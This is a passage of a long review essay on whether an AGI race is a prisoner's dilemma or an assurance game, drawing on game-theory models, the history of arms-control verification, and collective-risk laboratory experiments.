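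Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give an exact condition for when a race is a prisoner's dilemma. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to build it. Let A be the value of being first, B the value of being second, x the chance that a country at the normal pace still beats an accelerating rival, and c the expected cost to both countries if either accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

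(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. If being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and the slower country still wins one time in five, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 2.4 and in an assurance game if it is higher.

In this model the shared danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country should always accelerate if its rival does. At 20 per cent, refraining was the best choice for A and B whatever the other did, but that can't happen in this model. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if a second accelerating country added to the danger.

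They also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If one country accelerates, its rivals can punish it by accelerating in later rounds, but this threat is useless once somebody has won. Cooperation is most likely to last when AGI seems far off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. If that is right, an agreement becomes harder to keep as the countries get closer to AGI, which is also when they need it most.

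Rivals are rarely equal, and the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one of two countries to be ahead. Each can race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause for safety. When the countries are equal, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, each pauses if its rival does, provided the harm from a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever its rival does. Between these two thresholds, the outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to pause.

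When one country is well ahead, another possible outcome is what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain that might prevent this. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether the bargain works depends partly on how far apart the two countries are.

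A "pause" in the model of Roussel and colleagues is only mild restraint, because even if both countries pause, one of them still goes on to build superintelligence safely. The model is therefore better evidence that self-interest can support slow, careful development than that it can support a lasting ban.

The AI companies discussed a slower pace in 2026. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-seeking firms could keep to a slower pace without government help. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk generally grows with the gap. Stopping doesn't remove the danger at once, because AI that is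 already too advanced stays risky until safety research catches up.

If the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. If it is high, pacing is stable and racing is not. Under pacing, a firm that is behind catches up, a firm that is ahead waits, and firms that are level stop if they are not too far ahead of safety research. For risks in between, both outcomes are stable, and the firms may end up in either. Faster safety research and more patience both favour pacing, but some danger of a race remains even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms could. These firms care only about their own profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

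Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder if firms can hide their latest AI for a while, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, finds that knowledge of teams' progress adds to the danger. The findings probably differ because teams in the older model choose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only make them hurry. Firms that can keep changing speed can use the same knowledge to slow down when a rival does. If this explanation is right, openness is more useful when rivals are able to stop.

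### Which game describes AI?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that a country's security depends on its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses while its rival continues therefore always becomes less secure, so both sides cut safety work to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe that destroys both countries. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while losing control of AI is a future one. Some politicians seem to think mainly about defeat. Lawfare quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz on the need to "outrace" China, and the Democrat Chuck Schumer's warning that a country behind in AI will be behind in everything.

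In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as people who favour a race believe, then a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack before the project is finished. Losing control of something that powerful would also threaten the country that built it, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. They conclude that each country would rather nobody built it, which makes the race an assurance game.

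For example, they give each country a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. With those numbers, a country should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will. This is why they think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect. But the numbers are only illustrative. They also say that a "non-negligible" chance of disaster is enough to make both countries prefer restraint, which is too strong. In the example of A and B, each would still build despite a 5 per cent chance of losing everything, which is not negligible.

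Another of their examples shows how a frightened country can decide to build. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of human extinction, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it, an outcome it considers as bad as extinction. It will then build, because 10 per cent is less than 20. This decision depends on the 20 per cent figure, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that such figures aren't fixed, because each country's choice affects what its rival does.

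Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain as much as people suppose, since rivals could steal its AI or sabotage its data centres. They think supporters of racing implicitly value a lone victory at 4, restraint by both at 3, a race at 2 and being left behind at 0. They lower the value of a lone victory to 3 and of a race to 1, so that racing is no better than refraining if the rival refrains. This is a fragile basis for restraint, because racing is still better if the rival races, and so the slightest doubt about the rival favours racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore look to deterrence and international cooperation to make restraint more attractive. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because they think no such rival exists.

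But Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects agreements to fail. He thinks governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that permanent supremacy is at stake. In the example, whatever raises leaders' estimate of p may also raise the winner's gain above 10. If that gain rose to 20, A would build alone whenever p was below about 17 per cent, rather than 9 per cent.

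Hunter Ash argues that a country can deter an attack by owning nuclear weapons without using them, but that, on the view of people who fear AI, building a superintelligence already sets it loose. A country that refrains from building one therefore has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50 per cent. That holds only if the gain from winning is greater than the loss from disaster, which is a strange view for a government to take of its citizens' deaths. It may be less strange for an individual leader. According to a reply to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, someone who expects AI to cure ageing might see victory as the difference between dying and living almost forever.

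People who are that hopeful about AI may not want even mutual restraint. If the winner gained 20, the loser still lost 10 and P were only 2 per cent, A and B could each expect 2.9 from a race, more than the 0 they get if neither builds. Game theorists call this Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a Deadlock game for each round of a longer race, in which players who cut corners may lose everything at the end. Two players who are always careful earn 59 each over the whole race, while two who are never careful earn 68 each if they escape disaster. An agreement to be careful would therefore benefit them both only if the chance of disaster were above about 13 per cent.

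Others doubt that AI is a race at all. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written in the GPT-4 era, Scott Alexander asks who won the race for electricity, cars or computers. Some inventors became rich, but the balance of power hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three. Alexander thought a lead of a few months would be decisive only if AI began to improve itself extremely fast, and that nobody would then have time to make it safe. This exception is more important now that Amodei reports that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors.

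One side can also race while the other does not. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, although President Trump talks of the United States leading China and winning. If they are right, the United States may be about to provoke the race it fears.

History doesn't settle the dispute either. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The record is discouraging, but it fits both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game in which the players didn't trust each other.

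The models largely agree on what matters: how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, how much the winner gains, how much danger a second builder adds, and what each side expects of the other. But in the example, raising p from 5 to 10 per cent turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and nobody can estimate the danger of superintelligence that precisely. The game may also differ between rivals, since a government can fine companies under its control for cheating, but nobody can fine a great power. A government that mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma will join a race that neither side wanted, while one that makes the opposite mistake will trust a rival that gains by cheating. A government may never learn the true chance of catastrophe in time, but it is more likely to find out whether its rival is building the technology.

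## Why rivals find it hard to check on each other

Two governments that would each stop building if the other did could let inspectors in and avoid the cost of the race, but they seldom do. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, or 2.2 per cent of global economic output, mostly without any agreed limits on weapons.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments often refuse each other access because inspections close enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. They think the fear that the other side will cheat in secret is only part of the explanation, because inspections could address it. A government can't easily prove how hard it would fight, but it can prove that a factory isn't making missiles by letting the other side walk through it. With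 enough access, each side would catch any cheating at once and could respond before losing ground, so even rivals in a prisoner's dilemma could keep an agreement without trusting each other.

### The model

Two states are bargaining over something such as territory. One, the suspect, could arm itself, and the other, the watcher, wants to prevent this. In each period the watcher either offers a settlement or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or its own arms build-up. If the suspect accepts the offer, it then decides whether to try to arm. Everyone sees a successful attempt immediately, but the watcher has only some chance of detecting a failed one. The suspect can raise that chance by opening itself to monitoring, though this may also help the watcher in a war.

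In the model, a state suspected of arming tries to arm if there is no deal, because a stronger state gets better offers. It also refuses monitoring, because openness would weaken it in a war. It isn't trying to hide its arming, which its rival already assumes. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of a secret weapons programme.

In a deal, the watcher makes more generous offers for as long as it detects no arming. Coe and Vaynman call the deal "closed" if the watcher relies on what it can learn without the suspect's help, through spies, satellites and intercepted messages. A closed deal is possible only if

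δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects a failed attempt. S is the surplus, the total the deal saves the two states. G is how much better off the suspect would be newly armed than caught and punished, k is the cost of an attempt, and δ is the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next period. The right side is the suspect's expected profit from cheating. The left side is the most it can expect to lose by cheating, since it forfeits its reward if the attempt succeeds or is detected, and the watcher will never offer a reward larger than S. The transparency requirement is the lowest τ that satisfies the condition.

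In an example with invented numbers, everything in dispute is worth 20. Without a deal the watcher attacks, and the war leaves it with 12.5 and the suspect with 5.5. The war therefore destroys 2, which a deal would save. A newly armed suspect could expect 11.5, which is 6 more than it gets from the war. An attempt to arm uses up 0.1, and δ is 0.95. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected gain from cheating is 0.95 × 0.1 × 6 − 0.1 = 0.47, and the watcher needs about a 16 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. Raising the chance of success to 30 per cent raises the expected gain to 1.61 and the detection chance the watcher needs to about 78 per cent.

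A larger surplus has the opposite effect. If the deal saved 4 instead of 2 and nothing else changed, the 78 per cent would fall to about 18 per cent. So if both governments expect a race to end very badly, they can manage with much weaker monitoring.

How much monitoring an agreement needs also depends on its goal. Coe and Vaynman note that a skilled state limited to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less watching than one limited to none, because a few secret bombs would change the balance of power much less. By the same logic, an agreement to stop a technology from being built at all would need more monitoring than one that only limits it.

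If the watcher's own intelligence isn't good enough, the suspect can admit inspectors, which makes the deal "open". Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether the suspect was arming, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a suspect that cheated would face the same response, just as quickly, as it would without a deal. So the watcher would risk nothing by agreeing, and both sides would save money for as long as the deal lasted.

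Real inspectors also learn other things, which the watcher may use to attack. A deal must therefore give the watcher at least as much as it could win by attacking a state it has inspected, and give the suspect at least as much as it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. A deal is possible only if these two amounts add up to no more than there is to share. In the invented example, the watcher expects 12.5 from a war without inspections. If arming has a 10 per cent chance of success, inspections can raise that to about 14.0 before a deal becomes impossible. If the chance is 30 per cent, the limit is about 12.8. So when the suspect can arm faster, closer inspection is needed, but less inspection is possible without ruling out a deal.

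Rivals can't reach a deal if the watcher needs more monitoring than the suspect can safely allow. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman extend their model to two states that can both arm. In that version, an agreement fails if either state faces a severe trade-off between allowing monitoring and staying secure.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its own intelligence couldn't provide this. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected years later over a family quarrel. But the United States was also helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to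 coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons work also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors who questioned its staff could learn how to get at him. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to this office and to Saddam's palaces, and on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. The tapes are good evidence of why Iraq resisted, but the claim about the war is less certain. The US government was already trying to overthrow Saddam and might not have been satisfied with disarmament.

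Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties, without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one. The powers never agreed on limits for armies and air forces, which were harder to watch. Conscription produced trained men who could be called up quickly, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have told the difference, as Allied inspectors had done in defeated Germany, and France insisted on inspections. Britain refused because they would have shown possible enemies how little it had in store, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". They would also have shown France, which might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

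The naval treaties held back spending on large warships until the mid-1930s. Monitoring from a distance worked well enough to detect a secret battleship, but spies could not tell when a ship slightly exceeded its tonnage limit. Maurer (2018) notes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that Germany and Japan cheated on their naval commitments.

In 1964, during the Cold War, the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately disliked the idea of inspections too, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American warheads. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced a similar agreement, SALT I, without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this agreement to better spy satellites. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines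 more reliably than missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines.

Vaynman has since given a different explanation. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet launch sites by 1962. The difficulty was that the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for weapons and space flights. By the late 1960s it was putting its missiles in underground silos, which looked nothing like a space centre. The balance of forces had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, but by the early 1970s the two were roughly equal. Because all of this changed within a few years, comparing the two negotiations can't show how much each change mattered.

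The talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) concerned missiles on mobile launchers, which could avoid detection by satellites by moving at night. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union objected that inspectors would discover the strengths and weaknesses of its weapons. American officials later realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would let Soviet inspectors into factories that worked on stealth aircraft and radar.

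Verification was hard partly because a single Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had the same first stage but different second stages, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the missile's container. Inspectors could then identify a banned missile while learning little about the permitted one. Meanwhile, Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were mostly hiding disorder. In August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that foreign inspectors would see the shameful state of the Soviet divisions in Europe, and the politicians outvoted him. The two countries signed the treaty in December 1987. Clever design can reduce the trade-off between checking compliance and exposing secrets, but the scanner alone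 may not have been enough. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds of talks, and under an older leader the generals might have won the argument.

Coe and Vaynman chose these three rivalries because they differ widely in period, weapons and type of government. Using inflation-adjusted historical data on national military capabilities, they calculate that the three account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That does not mean the trade-off caused all of this spending, since some of the negotiations might have failed anyway and even a successful one would have left large forces in place.

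The documents in these cases show that the trade-off is real, because officials weighed what inspections would find against the information they would give away. But the cases were selected, so they can't establish how often the trade-off is the main obstacle. That would require looking at rivalries in which nobody proposed inspections, or in which inspections were safe and the talks still failed. The Soviet side of the record is also thin. The American record needs careful reading because the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and look worse for it.

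### When peaceful and military work look alike

Vaynman and Volpe avoid the problem of hand-picked cases by examining every type of weapon that states have used in modern times, grouped into 24 technologies. Almost all of these also have peaceful uses, so being dual-use can't by itself explain why governments limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe consider two features of each technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. This determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, because wider use means an inspector is likely to see more unrelated secrets.

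| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that rely on spying or on strictly limited inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections that states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, but it is easier to control than that suggests. Only inspectors can tell what an enrichment plant is producing. But nuclear plants are usually separate from other military and industrial sites, so inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their civilian nuclear programme, but they raised no wider military objection.

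Vaynman and Volpe place a technology in the "dead zone" if it is both hard to recognise as a weapon and widely used. Satellites entered the dead zone in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to sabotage it, and by then armed forces and businesses were both coming to depend on satellites. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the Shuttle was not a weapon, but couldn't find an acceptable way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration reported that inspections might reveal too much about other military and civilian work in space. Two further attempts at a ban also failed. Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biotechnology has a major arms control treaty, and that treaty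 has serious verification problems.

Their survey is broader than a study of a few rivalries, but it depends on their own judgement of how recognisable and widespread each technology is. Some of the technologies are also recent, so where there is no agreement, governments may not have tried very hard yet.

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail, because the signs of a system's purpose are hidden in its code and because AI will be part of so many other weapons and products. They suggest that governments limit harmful behaviour instead of the technology. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage is done. That would be too late for a technology that could kill everyone.

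Preventing superintelligence might be less hopeless than controlling military AI. Vaynman and Volpe leave components such as microprocessors out of their survey, so it doesn't test agreements that would monitor AI chips. And if superintelligence were banned for every purpose, inspectors would not need to tell military systems from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but would have done far too much economic damage. A ban on superintelligence would be much narrower, though inspectors would still have to distinguish forbidden systems from powerful but legal ones.

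Coe and Vaynman suggest several ways to ease the trade-off. Better sensors may replace inspectors. An agreement can limit the stage of production that is easiest to see, such as making nuclear material in a few large plants, and leave alone the stage that any military base could hide. A neutral body can also inspect and report only whether a state is complying. Both sides must then trust it to report honestly and to keep spies out, and the United Nations inspectors in Iraq reportedly failed to keep spies out.

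### Other reasons agreements fail

In the United States, many people blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control, because hawks in the government or the Senate reject any treaty that a rival might evade. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how much monitoring is enough. If inspections carried no risk, the government could demand as much monitoring as its hawks wanted. This argument holds for hawks who would accept a treaty they could verify, but not for those who ask for strict inspections in the hope that the other side will refuse.

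Governments may also want to win the race. The pursuit of advantage both helped to produce the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and nearly wrecked it. Maurer describes how Melvin Laird, the American defence secretary, first pressed for missile defences at a dozen sites, confident that American technology would outdo anything the Soviets could build. In 1969 the first phase passed the Senate only on the vice-president's casting vote. Laird then decided that Congress would not pay for the full system soon, and began to favour holding both countries to the same low limit. When Congress seemed more willing to pay, his department asked for four American sites for every Soviet one. The final treaty allowed two each. It also permitted research and let either side withdraw, and Laird's allies hoped to use both provisions later.

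Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that wants superiority should prefer a treaty that gives it the larger share to a more expensive arms race. But their model assumes that both states know what each could expect from a war or an arms race. If each side believes it would win, no treaty can offer both what they expect to gain by racing, even with perfect and harmless inspections. This may be a serious obstacle for AI, where the leader can change within months.

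David Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, doubts that better inspections would help much. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), he quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when needed least. The United States could easily reach agreements with Britain or France but doesn't need them. It might want agreements with Russia and China, but they want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve. Trachtenberg adds that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its missile force after the 1972 treaty, and that Russia violated the INF treaty, from which President Trump withdrew in his first term.

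Trachtenberg is right that a treaty doesn't remove the conflict behind an arms race, and that cheating is a real danger. But the INF treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, even though Ronald Reagan signed it with a country he had called an "evil empire". Russia violated the treaty later, after the inspections had ended on schedule. In the model's terms, Trachtenberg assumes that a deal creates almost no surplus. That is plausible when the dispute is over who leads the world, but not when both sides could die in the race.

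In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. The count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, so it exaggerates how often rivals bargain freely. She argues that agreements between enemies become more likely when politics in one country is unsettled, because a government that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less sure and takes a chance on an agreement with strict monitoring. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's political troubles at home. In September 1987, three months before the two countries signed the INF treaty, American officials were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. If Vaynman is right, campaigners needn't wait for two rivals to trust each other, but they should have a workable monitoring plan ready before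 the next change of leader.

Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that rival governments must want to negotiate before the question of inspections even arises. A government that seems eager for an agreement invites its rival to demand concessions elsewhere, so leaders hold back unless they think having no agreement is very dangerous. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 convinced American and Soviet leaders of that danger. Weisiger sees nothing comparable in recent years, and suspects that each decade without nuclear war makes the danger harder to believe in.

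## Experiments on collective restraint and surveys of belief in the danger

Whether leaders want an agreement depends largely on how dangerous they think it is to go without one. Economists can test whether greater risk makes people more cooperative by having students play games for small sums of money, though nobody can run a similar test on governments by raising the risk of nuclear war. In a collective-risk game, each member of a group can give up some money towards a shared target. Everyone keeps what they have left if the group reaches the target, but may lose it if the group falls short.

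Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, each player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and the group's target was €120, or €20 each. If a group missed the target, its members lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent. Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one when it was 50 per cent, and none when it was 10 per cent.

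A player who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20 for certain. If nobody paid anything, each player could expect to keep €36 at the lowest risk, €20 at the middle one and €4 at the highest. Gambling was therefore the better choice for groups facing a 10 per cent risk, and their failure to reach the target is not evidence against collective restraint. The result at 90 per cent is more worrying, because half the groups failed even though success was worth five times as much as doing nothing. Most of the groups that failed at this level missed the target narrowly, probably because some players paid less in the hope that others would make up the difference.

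### Promises and unequal players

Those students could see what the others had paid but could not discuss their plans. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) let players in some groups announce what they intended to pay, after the third and seventh rounds. As before, each of the 240 players had €40 and the groups had the same target, but the risk was always 50 per cent. A computer made everybody's payments for the first three rounds. In the equal groups it took €6 from each player. In the unequal groups it took €12 from three players and nothing from the other three, so three players had €12 less than the others when they began choosing their own payments.

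| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Players could break their pledges without penalty, but on average they paid close to what they had promised. With only ten groups, though, even the largest improvement, from two groups to six, would occur by chance about one time in twelve if pledges made no difference.

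Five of the equal groups without pledges succeeded, compared with one of Milinski's groups at the same risk. This could also be luck, but the incentives were different. Once the computer had taken the first €6, paying a fair share cost only €14 more and left a player with €20, while paying nothing more left €17 on average. Groups may therefore find it easier to finish a shared effort than to start one.

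In the unequal groups, the poorer players had €28 left after the third round. Paying an equal share from then on, another €14 each, would have left them with €14, no better on average than gambling. They had a reason to contribute only if the richer players paid more than an equal share, and in successful groups the richer players did so early. In the first round they controlled, the richer players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. When Tavoni and colleagues asked afterwards whether the rich should have paid more, 90 per cent of the poorer players agreed, but only 62 per cent of the richer ones did. Rivals in a technology race could similarly disagree about who should give up more. Stafford and Trager's proposed bargain, in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that holds back, is one way to settle this.

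*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a game in which players got better results when they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. The messages had no effect on the real free riders, but the other players succeeded by keeping up their own payments when the group fell behind. That can work for climate change, where one country can cut its emissions further to make up for another, but it would not work for a technology that a single builder could use to cause a catastrophe.

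### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) compared a known danger threshold with an unknown one. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, of which the first ten cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip contributed earned every player in the group 5 cents. When the threshold was known, each player lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips.

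In that version, the players knew both the loss and the threshold. In a second version, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and in a fourth, both the loss and the threshold were uncertain. A spinning wheel on the computer settled the unknown amounts after everyone had contributed. In all four versions, each player first proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

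| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average target proposed (chips) | Average group contribution (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 151 |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 149 | 156 |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 166 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 80 |

To see why an uncertain threshold does so much more damage than an uncertain loss, suppose first that the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the other nine players contribute 15 each. The tenth player could save €6 by contributing nothing, but would forfeit 75 cents in bonuses and trigger the €15 loss, so contributing is better. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, it still averages €15, so the player has the same reason to contribute.

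If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the first 100 lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, and the bonus adds 5 cents. A player who pays €1 for a chip therefore gets back only 20 cents, although the ten players together gain €2. The uncertainty turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Each player would be €14 better off if all ten contributed every chip than if none contributed any, but no player gains by contributing every chip alone.

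The students seem to have understood this. When the threshold was uncertain, they proposed higher targets and pledged about 16 chips each, but contributed about 8. Some said afterwards that they had made their proposals to encourage others to contribute. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent contributed at least as much as they had pledged.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed if the range of possible thresholds was narrow and fail if it was wide, and a further experiment strongly supported this. With the payoffs in their first experiment, groups should start to fail when the range is about 16 chips wide, because a €1 chip then reduces its buyer's expected loss by slightly less than €1. However, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of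 dangerous climate change*, groups cooperate more when they know that a threshold exists, even if they don't know where, than when there isn't one.

AI companies are in a similar position to the groups with an uncertain threshold, because nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it. A company can believe that enough further progress would end in disaster and still think its own next model is unlikely to cause it. Agreeing on a very cautious limit doesn't solve the problem by itself. About a third of the students facing an uncertain threshold proposed 200 chips, which would have been completely safe, but a player who then held back a few chips would have added only a few percentage points to the risk. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest giving countries another reason to take part, such as trade restrictions on those that stay out. Research that showed where the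 danger begins could also help, if it was precise enough.

In both groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, a single player contributed far less than promised. So even when the incentives favour restraint, one person out of ten can make it fail by being careless, confused or spiteful.

The players in these games risked a few tens of euros, while a government deciding whether to build a weapon risks its citizens' lives. Larger stakes might make people more careful, or more afraid of being the only one to hold back. Governments can also do things the students could not, such as sending inspectors and punishing cheats, and they have to satisfy voters, generals and industries. The success rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often real negotiations would succeed. The finding about uncertain thresholds is more likely to apply outside the laboratory, because it depends on the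 ratio between costs and benefits. A chip would still return only a fifth of its price to its buyer if every sum in the game were a billion times larger.

### Racing for a prize

Players in a collective-risk game can hold back, but they can't win anything by getting ahead of each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, describes a game in which they can. Participants were recruited online between June 2024 and July 2025, and 340 completed the experiment. They played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a one in five chance of ending each round. The player with the most steps won 100 tokens,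 worth £2.

Only the winner could be penalised for choosing Unsafe. A winner who had chosen it every time had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the version, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict how they would play.

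At a 90 per cent risk, two players who always chose Unsafe would end with about 7 tokens each on average, compared with 59 if both were always safe. But in a nine-round race, a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who was always safe would win by half a step with only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, and could expect about 99 tokens. A small breach was therefore much more tempting than an all-out race, and each breach gave the other player a reason to respond.

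The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han noticed this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that it doesn't prove cause and effect. The evidence for the claim in their title is weaker still. Players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe in the simplest analysis that includes players' positions. The expected effect, that players who fall behind choose Unsafe more often, appears only in a more complicated analysis, after rounds in which both players had been safe, and it is barely statistically significant.

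If people do mostly copy their rivals, believable promises could slow a race, but players in the experiment could not make any. An unsafe winner also lost only their own earnings, so the experiment is better evidence about companies that risk their own money than about companies that endanger everyone.

### Role-playing the AI race

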